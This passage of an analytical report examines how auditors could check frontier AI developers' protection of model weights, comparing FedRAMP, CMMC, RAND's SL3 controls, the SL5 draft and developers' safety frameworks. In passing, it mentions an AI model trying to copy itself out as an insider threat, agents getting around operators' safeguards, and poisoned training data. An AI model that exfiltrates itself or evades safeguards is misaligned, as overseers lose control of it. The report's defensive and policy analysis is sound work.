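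The blanks let both a hospital agency and a missile command use the catalogue, but they also allow one organization to comply with AC-2 by reviewing accounts weekly and another by reviewing them yearly. FedRAMP fills in many of the blanks. Its High baseline calls for monthly reviews of accounts with special privileges and reviews of other accounts every six months. The EU's Code of Practice also uses a six-month interval for reviewing permission to access unreleased weights.

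A companion volume, SP 800-53A, tells assessors how to check each control. It breaks the control into small statements that are either true or false, and offers three methods for settling them:

- To examine, the assessor reads policies, account lists, approval tickets and system settings.
- To interview, the assessor asks the managers who approve access, and the engineers who set it up, what they do.
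- To test, the assessor makes the system do something and compares the result with what should happen.

The methods catch different failures. Interviews and tickets may reveal that engineers are ignoring a good policy. But every ticket could be in order even if somebody had set the storage system to let any employee open the weight files. A test would expose that fault within minutes. The assessor would try to open a weight file from an ordinary account that lacks approval and see whether the system refuses. The volume also lets assessors work at three levels of depth and coverage, from basic to comprehensive, so two assessors can both follow the procedure while one examines far more evidence.

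The catalogue includes a stricter version of the access rule, called dual authorisation, in which the system carries out a sensitive action only after two authorised people approve it. This stops a single dishonest manager from letting an accomplice in. None of NIST's standard baselines, including High, contains this control. An assessor working from the baseline would look for approval and separation of duties, and would have no reason to fail a provider that lets one manager alone approve access to the weights.

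### FedRAMP's baseline and what follows approval

FedRAMP checks cloud services that federal agencies use. Under its older route, Rev5, the provider first judges how much harm a breach would cause, which puts the service in a Low, Moderate or High category. The High baseline has 410 controls and control enhancements. A provider cannot drop one just because its own managers accept the risk, and if it cannot meet one, it has to justify an alternative.

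The provider draws a boundary around the service and writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control. An accredited outside assessor writes a test plan, applies the three methods and reports every weakness. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, based one of their models of AI regulation on this sequence: an impact level, a plan, an outside assessment, authorisation, then monitoring and renewal. They also noted that requirements that are too strict may drive developers away from any scheme that companies join to win federal business.

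Unresolved weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists when the provider will fix each one. The deadlines are usually 30 days for high-risk weaknesses, 90 for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. An agency official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, so a service can be approved with known weaknesses. After approval, the provider scans for software flaws and updates the list every month, and an assessor retests a portion of the controls every year. FedRAMP or the agency can suspend or revoke approval.

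For the access rule, the assessor would compare the provider's account list with its approvals, interview the people who grant access, and try to get access without approval. This is a more demanding check than ISO 27001 guarantees. But the assessment covers only what matters to the security of federal information, which includes a copy of the weights that serves a federal agency. The copy on the training cluster is probably not covered unless the cluster shares staff accounts or storage with the system serving the agency.

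### The move to FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is now replacing much of this procedure. It launched a new route called 20x in March 2025, and its *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June 2026 that 20x was no longer a pilot and was open to cloud providers generally. The new rules took effect on 4 July 2026 for new 20x certifications, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They will apply to existing certifications and new Rev5 ones from 1 January 2027, though some rules have different dates. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. It intends to keep the rules stable until the end of 2028, according to the government technology trade outlet MeriTalk.

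The biggest change for an assessor is the form of the requirements. As FedRAMP explained before the launch, Rev5 has hundreds of controls, while 20x has a smaller set of Key Security Indicators that describe outcomes. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to "persistently" review how effective its security training is. A Rev5 assessor could count how many staff had completed a course, but a 20x assessor has to check whether the provider keeps measuring what staff learned. Each indicator still links to the related SP 800-53 controls, and FedRAMP was adding more of these links in October 2026.

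The indicators should also produce a different kind of evidence. FedRAMP wants measurable evidence of providers' security that several agencies can reuse, which favours records taken directly from the running system over written descriptions. One indicator from the pilot called for access that is limited to what the task requires and granted only when needed. For weights, a researcher's permission would expire after the experiment, so the 500 standing grants might shrink to a few dozen on any given day. However, the wording does not require a manager to approve each person, so a provider might meet it with software that automatically grants access to anyone whose role allows it.

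Providers will also notify FedRAMP of significant changes to a service under set rules, instead of requesting approval as they used to. This suits companies that alter their systems weekly, but it gives the government less opportunity to object before a provider, for example, moves its model weights to a new storage system.

FedRAMP has also begun issuing a "certification" instead of an "authorisation", and FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that certification classes will replace impact levels. Anyone who wrote "FedRAMP High" into a rule or a scale, as RAND did under SL4, will need to decide which class corresponds to it and whether meeting that class's outcome indicators gives the same protection as meeting 410 controls.

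### CMMC: a mandatory list with a score

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which Congress told the Pentagon to build on for AI, has the most prescriptive grading rules of the four. It has three levels. Level 1 protects routine contract information with 15 basic requirements. Level 2 protects controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings. *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's chief information officer, puts Level 2 at 110 requirements in 14 families, all from the NIST list SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 more, according to the rule's text in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

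Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, an assessor marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. A requirement is met only if every objective under it is satisfied, and drafts, working papers and unapproved policies do not count as evidence. The company's score starts at 110 points and can fall below zero. It loses five, three or one for each requirement it fails, depending on how much damage the failure could do.

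Four of the Level 2 requirements apply directly to the access rule. Limiting the system to authorised users and limiting what those users can do are worth five points each. Least privilege is worth three. Separation of duties, the requirement that comes closest to forbidding people from approving their own access, is worth one.

The points matter because a company may receive conditional status with a few requirements unmet, though the status expires if it doesn't fix them within 180 days. The company must score at least 88 points out of 110, according to the training site Ancitus, and can generally postpone only one-point requirements. A company that failed to limit its systems to authorised users would therefore get no status, despite scoring 105. If its only failure was letting a manager approve his own access, it could score 109 and hold conditional status while it fixed the problem.

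A perfect score can also hide exceptions. The assessor counts a requirement as met if the company is properly managing a temporary deficiency or has described a lasting exception in its security plan. A finding of "not applicable" counts as met too. These rules are reasonable for an old machine that cannot run modern software, but a reader who sees a score of 110 cannot tell whether an exception applies to the most important server.

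CMMC Level 3 is meant for information that capable state attackers want. Its additional requirements include a security team on duty around the clock, active searches for intruders, and penetration tests at least once a year. A company needs a full Level 2 score before government assessors will check it for Level 3. The Pentagon adopted only some of the enhanced requirements in NIST SP 800-172 and left out the first one on access control, dual authorisation of critical or sensitive operations, so even CMMC's highest level does not require two people to approve them.

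CMMC sets stricter rules for outside assessors than SOC 2 or ISO 27001 does. eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires participating staff to pass a government background check and the firm to disclose foreign ownership or influence. Government assessors must first examine the firm's own systems against the Level 2 requirements. At least two certified assessors work on each case, another from outside the team reviews the quality of their work, and the firm keeps its records for six years. A company that disputes a finding can appeal to the firm and then to the Accreditation Body. Assessors of weight security would need similar vetting, because a foreign agency could use their notes to find weaknesses in a developer's defences.

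For now, few contractors have to face these assessors. Under the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a contractor without a current passing result cannot win a contract that requires one. The Pentagon planned to phase in this requirement, starting with self-assessments in November 2025 and adding outside certification a year later. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reported that the Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, saying that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work.

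Contractors must still protect the information during the pause. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that, for now, contracts may ask only for self-assessments and may not require an outside assessor or a Level 3 assessment. The DoD CIO says the Pentagon will still carry out some assessments itself. The pause was still in force on 18 November 2026, when small contractors testified to Congress. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare, pay an assessor and fix any problems. That cost is a serious objection for a machine shop, but much less so for a frontier developer.

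Under a self-assessment, the contractor scores itself every three years and affirms its compliance every year. The threat of a lawsuit deters false scores. In November 2026 two related defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle Justice Department claims that they billed the government while knowing they did not meet its security requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists missing security plans and inaccurate assessments among the allegations. The government did not need to show that any files had been stolen. But the alleged conduct dates back to January 2018, so the threat of a lawsuit may take years to correct a false score.

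CMMC has the same gap as section 1513. Its assessors look only at systems that handle government information, so a developer's research cluster can fall outside the assessment unless the government marks the weights there as controlled information. Defence officials may change the procedure. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

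### What a sample of 25 can miss

All these assessors have limited time, so they usually check only a sample when a control operates hundreds of times. Accounting firms often select about 25 items for a control that staff use every day. The hypothetical example of the 500 grants shows how much such a sample can reveal.

Suppose five of the 500 grants are improper, because nobody approved them or because people approved their own. The assessor picks 25 grants at random and recognises an improper one on sight. The chance that the first improper grant escapes is 475 in 500, since 475 grants lie outside the sample. If it does, 474 of the remaining 499 places lie outside the sample, which gives the chance for the second, and so on:

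(475 ÷ 500) × (474 ÷ 499) × (473 ÷ 498) × (472 ÷ 497) × (471 ÷ 496) ≈ 0.77

The assessor misses all five improper grants about 77 percent of the time. If only one grant is improper, the assessor misses it 95 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of missing every improper grant for other sample sizes.

| Grants checked, out of 500 | One improper | Five improper | 25 improper |
|---|---|---|---|
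| 25 | 95% | 77% | 27% |
| 60 | 88% | 53% | 4% |
| 225 | 55% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repeated sampling can still miss improper grants. If the same five remain for three years and an assessor draws a fresh sample of 25 each year, the chance of finding none of them is about 46 percent.

Auditors normally ask whether a control works most of the time, and a sample of 25 suits that question. If all 25 grants are proper, the assessor can say with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 43 of the 500 are improper. That is useful for expense claims, where a few bad ones do little harm, but a single improper grant of access to model weights may be enough for a thief to steal them.

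How much the missed grants matter depends on the attacker. A criminal who steals a random employee's password gains little from five improper grants on top of 495 proper ones, because they raise the number of accounts that can open the weights by only about 1 percent. Such a criminal would benefit if the approval process had collapsed, and a clean sample is good evidence that it has not. An intelligence agency that has recruited one employee needs only a single grant for that employee, and it can wait until a careless manager or a software fault supplies one. A sample is least likely to find an improper grant when there is only one.

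The assessor also has to trust the list the sample is drawn from. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), voluntary guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, addresses this in its test of secure development. The auditor obtains a full inventory of models, compares it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems to find any that are missing, and only then selects a sample. Under the guidelines, auditors also confirm that training environments fall within the scope of a company's SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit. The same method would work for weights, with the inventory listing every copy and every account that can read it. Without the comparison against other records, auditors could miss a forgotten checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, and never sample the accounts that can read it.

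### Checking every grant

A script could check all 500 grants in seconds. It would read the live permissions from the storage system, match each one to an approval, and report any grant without a match, any approval that came after access began, and any person who approved their own request. Every entry in the bottom row of the table is zero because the script checks every grant. It could also run every hour, which would catch a grant created on Monday and deleted on Wednesday, months before an annual audit.

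Checks are easiest to automate when the rule is exact. A developer can directly code the rule "A manager other than the applicant must approve before access starts", but can code "Access is appropriate to the user's role" only after writing down which roles need which weights. FedRAMP 20x states its requirements as outcomes, which could make automatic checks harder to specify even though the programme is meant to increase their use. Providers will have to turn each outcome into measurements of their own.

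The assessor would check the script instead of reading 25 tickets. The script must read the right systems and cover every copy of the weights, and the people it monitors must not be able to edit its results. An error in the script would affect all 500 grants, so the assessor should plant a few improper grants and see whether the script reports them. The assessor should also check system administrators separately, because they can often read files without a grant that the script would list.

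A full check still shows only that an approval exists for each grant. If a manager approves every request without reading it, or takes a bribe to approve one, the record looks the same as for a proper grant. To catch this, the assessor would have to ask why each person needs the weights, which takes time and some knowledge of the research. If the developer cuts the list from 500 people to 25, the assessor can do this for everyone in about the time the sample used to take.

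## Comparing the standards' controls with the ways weights can be stolen

Even if a developer checks every access grant, someone who was never granted access could still steal its weights. A supplier might alter a server before delivery, or an intruder might use a flaw in the storage software to read the weights without logging in. An audit can find weak defences against these attacks only if its list of controls requires such defences.

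Two lists of controls for frontier developers appeared in 2026, both based on SP 800-53. RAND wrote one to defend against criminals and insiders, and the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wrote the other to defend against the most capable states.

### RAND's 262 controls against criminals and insiders

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) proposes 262 controls for stopping organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53 to address 31 attack routes that it considers highly feasible. It designed the controls to be added in stages over six to twelve months, which is a target rather than a measured result.

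Leaving out the eight routes that RAND's experts rated least feasible for criminals leaves 30 of the original 38, so the 31 routes in the new list are probably almost the same set, though RAND may have redefined some of them. If the lists do nearly match, a developer that met all 262 controls would have some defence on every route a criminal gang is likely to try, and perhaps none on the routes that only states use. Intelligence agencies also take ordinary routes when they are open, so SL3 would slow them down too.

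RAND's 2026 list is shorter than FedRAMP High's 410 controls, but this doesn't make it weaker, because FedRAMP has to cover everything a federal agency needs from a cloud service, including recovery after a flood, while a list for weights can concentrate on theft. Where the controls come from matters more to an auditor than how many there are. RAND (2024) did not intend its earlier lists for compliance checks, but the 2026 controls come from a catalogue with published test procedures. An assessor could use those procedures, changing them wherever RAND adapted a control.

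Some protections for weights have no close equivalent in the general schemes. RAND (2024) explained in its full study that most work with a model does not require free access to the whole file, so a developer can make staff use an interface that resists copying. A researcher might send an experiment to a service that loads the weights, runs the experiment and returns only the results. RAND listed such interfaces under SL3. An assessor can test one by trying to get the file out through it. ISO 27001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP High do not ask for a copy-resistant interface by name, so an assessor who follows them might never look for one.

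A separate RAND table lists controls for model weights and the threats each should reduce. RAND matches the first control, encrypting the weights and limiting access to authorised staff, to four threats, including model theft and supply-chain attacks. The table does not show how much a control helps against each threat. For example, encryption does little against a supplier who has planted code on the machine that decrypts the weights.

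### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 of the SL5 standard in March 2026, with contributions from engineers from frontier developers, data-centre operators and government security specialists. The standard is designed to defend against OC5 operations and is mainly for developers that are close to having their own models do their AI research. At that stage, they argue, a model's value comes increasingly from its work inside the company and less from sales to customers, which makes it more realistic to cut the model off from the internet. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

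The draft has 43 controls in 10 families of the NIST catalogue. Eleven concern networks and communications, and nine concern suppliers. All 43 cover needs with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. A developer that met all of them would still fall short of SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues also expect it to meet most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The online *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that handle secret information, which includes FedRAMP High. The SL5 catalogue is unfinished, and two of its four optional overlays are placeholders.

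About half of the 43 controls already belong to NIST's High baseline, but the SL5 draft changes what they require. For example, NIST's version of SC-7, on protecting the boundary of a system, allows connections to outside networks only through managed gateways, while the SL5 draft forbids outside connections altogether. A developer could meet SC-7 under FedRAMP and fail it under SL5, so an auditor who compares the two lists by code number will learn little.

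The draft protects the weights by putting one closed area inside another:

- The outer area is a network with no connection to the internet. It can span several sites, and researchers and AI models run their experiments there.
- Inside it are "weight enclaves", the only places where systems can read the weights of a protected model. Each enclave sits in a single building.
- Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively.
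- Special hardware caps how much data can leave an enclave each second. Anything larger has to leave on encrypted physical media.

The cap is the most original of these measures, because it should work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the intruder. The minimum time for a theft over the network is the size of the weights divided by the permitted rate. Suppose the weights take up 10 terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes per second:

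10,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 100,000,000 seconds, or a little over three years

A thief could shorten the theft by storing each weight less precisely. If that shrank the file to a quarter of its size, the theft would take about nine and a half months, which is within the several years an OC5 operation can last. The cap also limits legitimate work. A token of text takes about four bytes, so the enclave could send out 25,000 tokens per second, enough for 500 AI agents each writing 50 tokens per second. A developer that wanted 5,000 agents would need a cap ten times as high, which would cut the time needed for the theft to a tenth.

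Thiergart and colleagues suggest easing the conflict by processing outputs inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's lengthy reasoning and sending only the answer. They leave the size of the cap as an open question. The method also assumes that the weights are much larger than everything the enclave needs to send out.

The developer decides which models need this protection. An assessor could therefore find no fault with the enclave around one model while a newer model sits on an ordinary server because the developer has not yet designated it for protection. The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider, but this version contains no controls specific to that threat.

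### NIST's overlays have not reached frontier developers

NIST could give auditors an official list, but its project is at an early stage. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five overlays. Four are for organisations that use AI, whether as chatbots, predictive systems, single agents or groups of agents. The fifth is for AI developers and would matter most for frontier model weights.

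NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of one overlay, for predictive AI, in January 2026. Predictive AI covers systems that forecast or classify, such as software that scores loan applications. NIST asked for first comments by 13 February 2026 so that it could consider them for a full public draft. As of 20 October 2026, that outline was still the latest overlay text on the project's page, and the developers' overlay was only a proposal.

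The outline (NIST, 2026) also assumes a moderate-impact system that already has the moderate baseline in place. On the government's scale, a breach of such a system would do serious harm, while a breach of a high-impact system could be catastrophic. The moderate baseline may suit a bank's loan model, but it would be an odd starting point for weights that a hostile state might want. NIST could choose a higher baseline for the developers' overlay.

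Federal agencies have moved faster on AI agents that misbehave. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover agents that act without instruction to get around an operator's safeguards. Some steps, such as watching for unexpected activity, would also help against weight theft, but the practices are not a list of controls for protecting weights.

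### Which lists cover which routes

RAND's nine categories of attack are too detailed for comparing five schemes, but a few broad classes show most of the differences. RAND's Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, puts wiretaps, leaked signals and attacks on disconnected networks in one class and physical entry in another. The table uses six classes. "Required" means that every audited company must have some safeguard against the route, "optional" means that the company decides whether to have one, and "absent" means that the scheme has nothing specific to the route.

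| Route to the weights | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 | FedRAMP High | RAND's SL3 list | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Optional | Required, company picks the means | Required | Required | Required, through the baseline underneath |
| Insiders | Optional | Required, company picks the means | Required, without two-person approval | Required | Required, with two-person approval |
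| Zero-days | Optional | Required, company picks the means | Required, to limit the damage | Probably required | Required, to limit the damage |
| Supply-chain tampering | Optional | Optional for hardware | Required | Probably required | Required |
| Physical access | Optional | Required, company picks the means | Required | Probably required | Required |
| Signal leakage | Optional | Absent | Absent | Probably absent | Required |

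The ISO 27001 column has the same entry in every row because a company can leave out any control in the annex. SOC 2 requires a company to manage the risks from its suppliers, but not to inspect its servers for tampering.

The first two SL3 entries follow from RAND's stated targets, because stolen passwords are a standard method of criminal gangs. The "probably" entries are based on what such gangs can do. These gangs buy or find zero-days, insert malicious code into shared software and sometimes break into buildings, but they rarely have the equipment or patience to read a computer's stray signals.

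The table marks FedRAMP High "required" in five of six rows, but it records only whether a safeguard exists, not how strong it is. For physical access, FedRAMP High requires measures such as locks, guards and visitor records. The SL5 draft requires a pair of interlocking doors at every entrance, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present whenever the room is occupied, and one of them must escort anyone without that clearance. If the company leaves sensitive material out when the room is empty, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. Both schemes get the same mark, though a determined agency would find a building that meets the SL5 draft far harder to enter.

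The schemes also differ in how well they protect against insiders. The SL5 draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels by its access to protected models and critical systems. It requires the company to recheck people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13, and to interview the referees of staff at the top two levels. When two people approve an operation on the weights, at least one must be from the highest level. Under FedRAMP High, one approved administrator could still copy the weights alone.

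The schemes differ most clearly on signal leakage. Computers give off faint radio waves and change their power consumption as they work, and a nearby receiver can sometimes recover information from these signals. Weights run to terabytes, so a thief would be more likely to listen for an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long, and use it on a copy of the encrypted file. SP 800-53 has a control for this kind of leakage, but none of NIST's standard baselines includes it. The SL5 draft requires shielded rooms, filtered power and, for the machines that process protected models, shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Criminal gangs have many easier ways to steal weights, so a developer worried only about gangs loses little by skipping these protections.

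### Whether a list can describe a defence against states

Governments already write down their defences against foreign spies. US intelligence agencies have construction rules for the rooms where staff handle their most sensitive secrets, covering walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing, and officials accredit each room against them. Thiergart and colleagues borrow these rules for the SL5 draft. Congress likewise told the Pentagon, in section 1513, to build its AI security framework on existing numbered requirements. A list also suits the problem in one respect, because it helps ensure that nobody forgets one of the many ways to steal the weights.

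A list of controls also helps attackers, who can read it and look for a control that the developer applies badly. The SL5 draft was also written before anyone knew how to meet some of its requirements. For example, it calls for the AI chip itself to keep other software out of its memory, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for this. Commercial security claims for such chips also exclude physical attacks. An assessor applying the draft strictly today would have to fail a developer that uses Blackwell chips.

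An attacker could also hide instructions or corrupted examples in the outside text that a developer collects for training. The draft requires the developer to store such data separately, screen it automatically and have people review what the screening flags. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and they ask developers to invest in research on better methods. A developer could therefore comply fully and still fail to stop the attack.

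Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a weaker claim for their lists. Their framework for protecting research know-how covers 44 attack routes and five security levels, and they call it conditional rather than prescriptive. It describes the measures a company would likely need to protect a given secret from a given class of attacker, and the company decides which secrets deserve that protection. Each list is therefore an expert estimate, and at the highest security level the experts have little public evidence to base it on.

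Combining many controls helps less against strong attackers than against weak ones. RAND estimated that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the software that runs a company's AI models, while the most capable states have more than an 80 percent chance. Imagine a series of independent barriers, each of which an attacker breaks with the same probability:

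- An attacker who breaks each barrier 20 percent of the time gets through two of them 4 percent of the time, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
- An attacker who breaks each barrier 80 percent of the time gets through two of them 64 percent of the time, and it takes eight barriers to bring the chance below 20 percent.

The example is crude because RAND's figures assumed a company with basic security, and because real barriers are not independent, since one stolen administrator's account may get an attacker past several. But it suggests why the SL5 draft depends so much on physical limits such as the bandwidth cap. Skill at breaking software does not increase the physical capacity of a circuit, although a skilled attacker may look for another way out.

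### What an assessor can see

Under Rev5, FedRAMP has assessors determine whether controls are in place correctly, work as intended and produce the desired outcome, which is that the service meets the "established security and privacy requirements". If those requirements omit a way to steal weights, an assessor can report that the service meets all of them while that route stays open. Even for a route the requirements cover, assessors can inspect only some of the facts.

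| Requirement in the SL5 draft | What an assessor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed room | The walls have no gaps, the doors interlock and the shielding meets its measured specification | Whether a builder hid a device in the structure |
| A bandwidth cap | Test data leaves no faster than the limit | Whether another path leads out, and whether the limit is low enough |
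| Two network encryptors from different makers | The makers differ and both devices have the required certificates | Whether both contain the same hidden flaw |
| Screening of staff | Each file has the checks and interviews, with dates | Whether a screened employee works for a foreign agency |
| Signed software only | The machine refuses an unsigned program | Whether a signed program contains a flaw |
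| Tests on a sample of AI chips | The chips in the sample behave as specified | Whether someone altered a chip outside the sample |

An assessor can easily verify a sealed room because it is there to inspect. To show that the software has no unknown flaws, an assessor would have to rule out everything that could be wrong with it, and a test that finds nothing may have been the wrong test. Engineers can prove mathematically that a small program is free of certain kinds of flaw, but nobody has done so for all the software and chips in a training cluster.

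The first months of testing with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws, suggest how many flaws remain undiscovered. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) reports that the model flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws of high or critical severity at about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times the number an earlier Claude model had found. These are early figures from a programme run by the model's developer, and some of the flags may have been false alarms. Even so, the flaws existed before Mythos found them, and an assessor who checked a machine the previous week and saw every available update installed would have correctly recorded a pass.

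Assessors could also use such models by requiring developers to scan their own code and fix the flaws found. That would remove many flaws that criminals might otherwise discover, but it could not rule out flaws that a state has found with better tools or stockpiled in secret. For zero-days, assessors can therefore check only the requirements that limit what an intruder can do after getting in. For example, they don't need to know how someone might compromise a web server to confirm that it has no connection to the enclave.

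How much an auditor can see depends on the attacker. Criminals mostly exploit security gaps that somebody left open, and an assessor can check for those with the SL3 list. The unknowns in the right-hand column of the table, such as a planted device or a recruited employee, are mostly the work of intelligence agencies. An SL5 audit could therefore be thorough and honest and still leave out most of what would determine whether an OC5 operation succeeds.

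### Where private companies may need the government

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can do all of this alone. Their clearest example is staff screening. The draft copies the US government's long questionnaire for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. It cannot consult intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers might need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers. They also ask how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether developers can monitor staff as closely as the draft proposes in California and Illinois, whose laws limit monitoring. Several of the leading developers are based in California.

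Some equipment is also hard for private companies to get. The strongest network encryptors, certified by the National Security Agency, are available only to the government and its contractors, so the draft calls for a lower commercial grade and lists as an open question whether that is enough. A government programme for trusted chip makers is also open to private companies only when they are working on a government contract. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts that companies will need help from their state's intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of SL4 and SL5. It adds that auditors may want to check the AI chips, including their security features, for tampering. Auditors would need specialist equipment for this, and probably some knowledge of how states tamper with chips.

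The sealed room has the same problem, although it is the easiest item on the list to inspect. The government appoints an official to accredit each of its own secret rooms, but the SL5 draft gives that job to the developer's chief security officer or site security manager, who may well have overseen the building work. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An independent private assessor could repeat the measurements and remove the conflict of interest, but would not know which listening techniques foreign agencies are using now, because the government keeps much of what it knows about them secret.

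## What frontier developers have had checked so far

Frontier developers already let specialist groups test what their models can do, and let accountants and certifiers audit the companies' security. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give examples of both in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The non-profit METR tests models for dangerous abilities, Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, and the firm Irregular measures how well models can hack. Developers also obtain security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2.

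To judge how hard the weights would be to steal, outsiders depend on the certificates and on what the companies write about themselves.

### What a certificate on a trust page covers

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish their certifications in "trust centers", web pages where customers look up a supplier's security documents. Customers mainly want to know whether the supplier will protect their data, so the natural scope for these audits is the chat service or API that customers pay for. The machines behind that service have to hold the public model's weights, so the audit probably covers at least one copy. A model still in training has no customers, so the research cluster that holds it can fall outside ISO 27001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP audits.

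Gomez and colleagues concluded that the risks of using frontier models inside the company before release remain largely outside current external assurance. They also found little evidence that outsiders check whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks. Both conclusions draw on earlier research, which outsiders can't easily improve on because companies rarely publish the reports behind their certificates. A regulator could find out what the audits cover by asking each developer for the scope statement of its ISO 27001 certificate and the system description in its latest SOC 2 report. If neither mentions training or research systems, the certificate and report are not evidence of how the developer protects unreleased weights.

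Some certificates cover a single component. Amazon encrypts its models' checkpoints with AES-256 and protects the keys with a service certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. This certificate is relevant to unreleased weights because it is evidence that a thief would struggle to extract a key from the equipment. It does not cover which engineers may ask the equipment to decrypt a file. By Amazon's own description, those engineers must belong to the right permission groups and log in with hardware tokens.

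### What the safety frameworks promise

Amazon's description comes from its frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer explains how it will handle models with dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, and that all except South Korea's Naver addressed the security of weights. The table shows what the five best-known developers had promised by then.

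| Developer | Yardstick | Promise on weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) | Strong protection against most attackers, but not against states that target the company |
| OpenAI | Its own High and Critical capability levels | Six groups of security practices at High, and additional safeguards during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's security levels | SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do |
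| Meta | Its own Moderate, High and Critical risk levels | Access for a core research team at High and for a few experts at Critical, with protection against hacking |
| xAI | "A motivated non-state actor" | Security sufficient to stop such an attacker |

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five that ties its own models to RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or high-impact cyberattacks, although SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. It reserves SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI development. It recommends SL4 for models that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities, but says the whole field must adopt that level of security.

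Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". An assessor could count the people with access, but would have to judge Meta's finances to decide whether stronger protection was commercially practicable. xAI claims that its security is already sufficient. A skilled team could test that claim by trying to steal the weights, but an assessor with a checklist would first need to know which controls xAI relies on.

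*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve companies' frameworks and found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, triple the median of about 18 percent. The grades cover each whole framework, not just weight security, so a company with a poor grade may still protect its weights well. But an Illinois auditor, who has to check whether a developer has kept its own commitments, will face the same vagueness.

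### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR quotes, requires developers of High-capability models to follow practices in six areas, including access management, supply-chain security, and "auditing and transparency". For Critical models, OpenAI promised additional safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release them. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical if it finds and builds working zero-day attacks against many well-defended systems without human help. Anyone who stole such a model would gain a kind of tool that only the strongest attackers had before.

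OpenAI did not list the additional safeguards, writing that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* called the details of what OpenAI would do, how and when vague or missing. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra as a critical cyber risk. Using the 2025 text alone, an assessor could check whether OpenAI added any safeguards while developing Astra, but not whether they were the right ones. The assessor would need whatever OpenAI has since written to specify the safeguards, and access to both the development environment and the public service.

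### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

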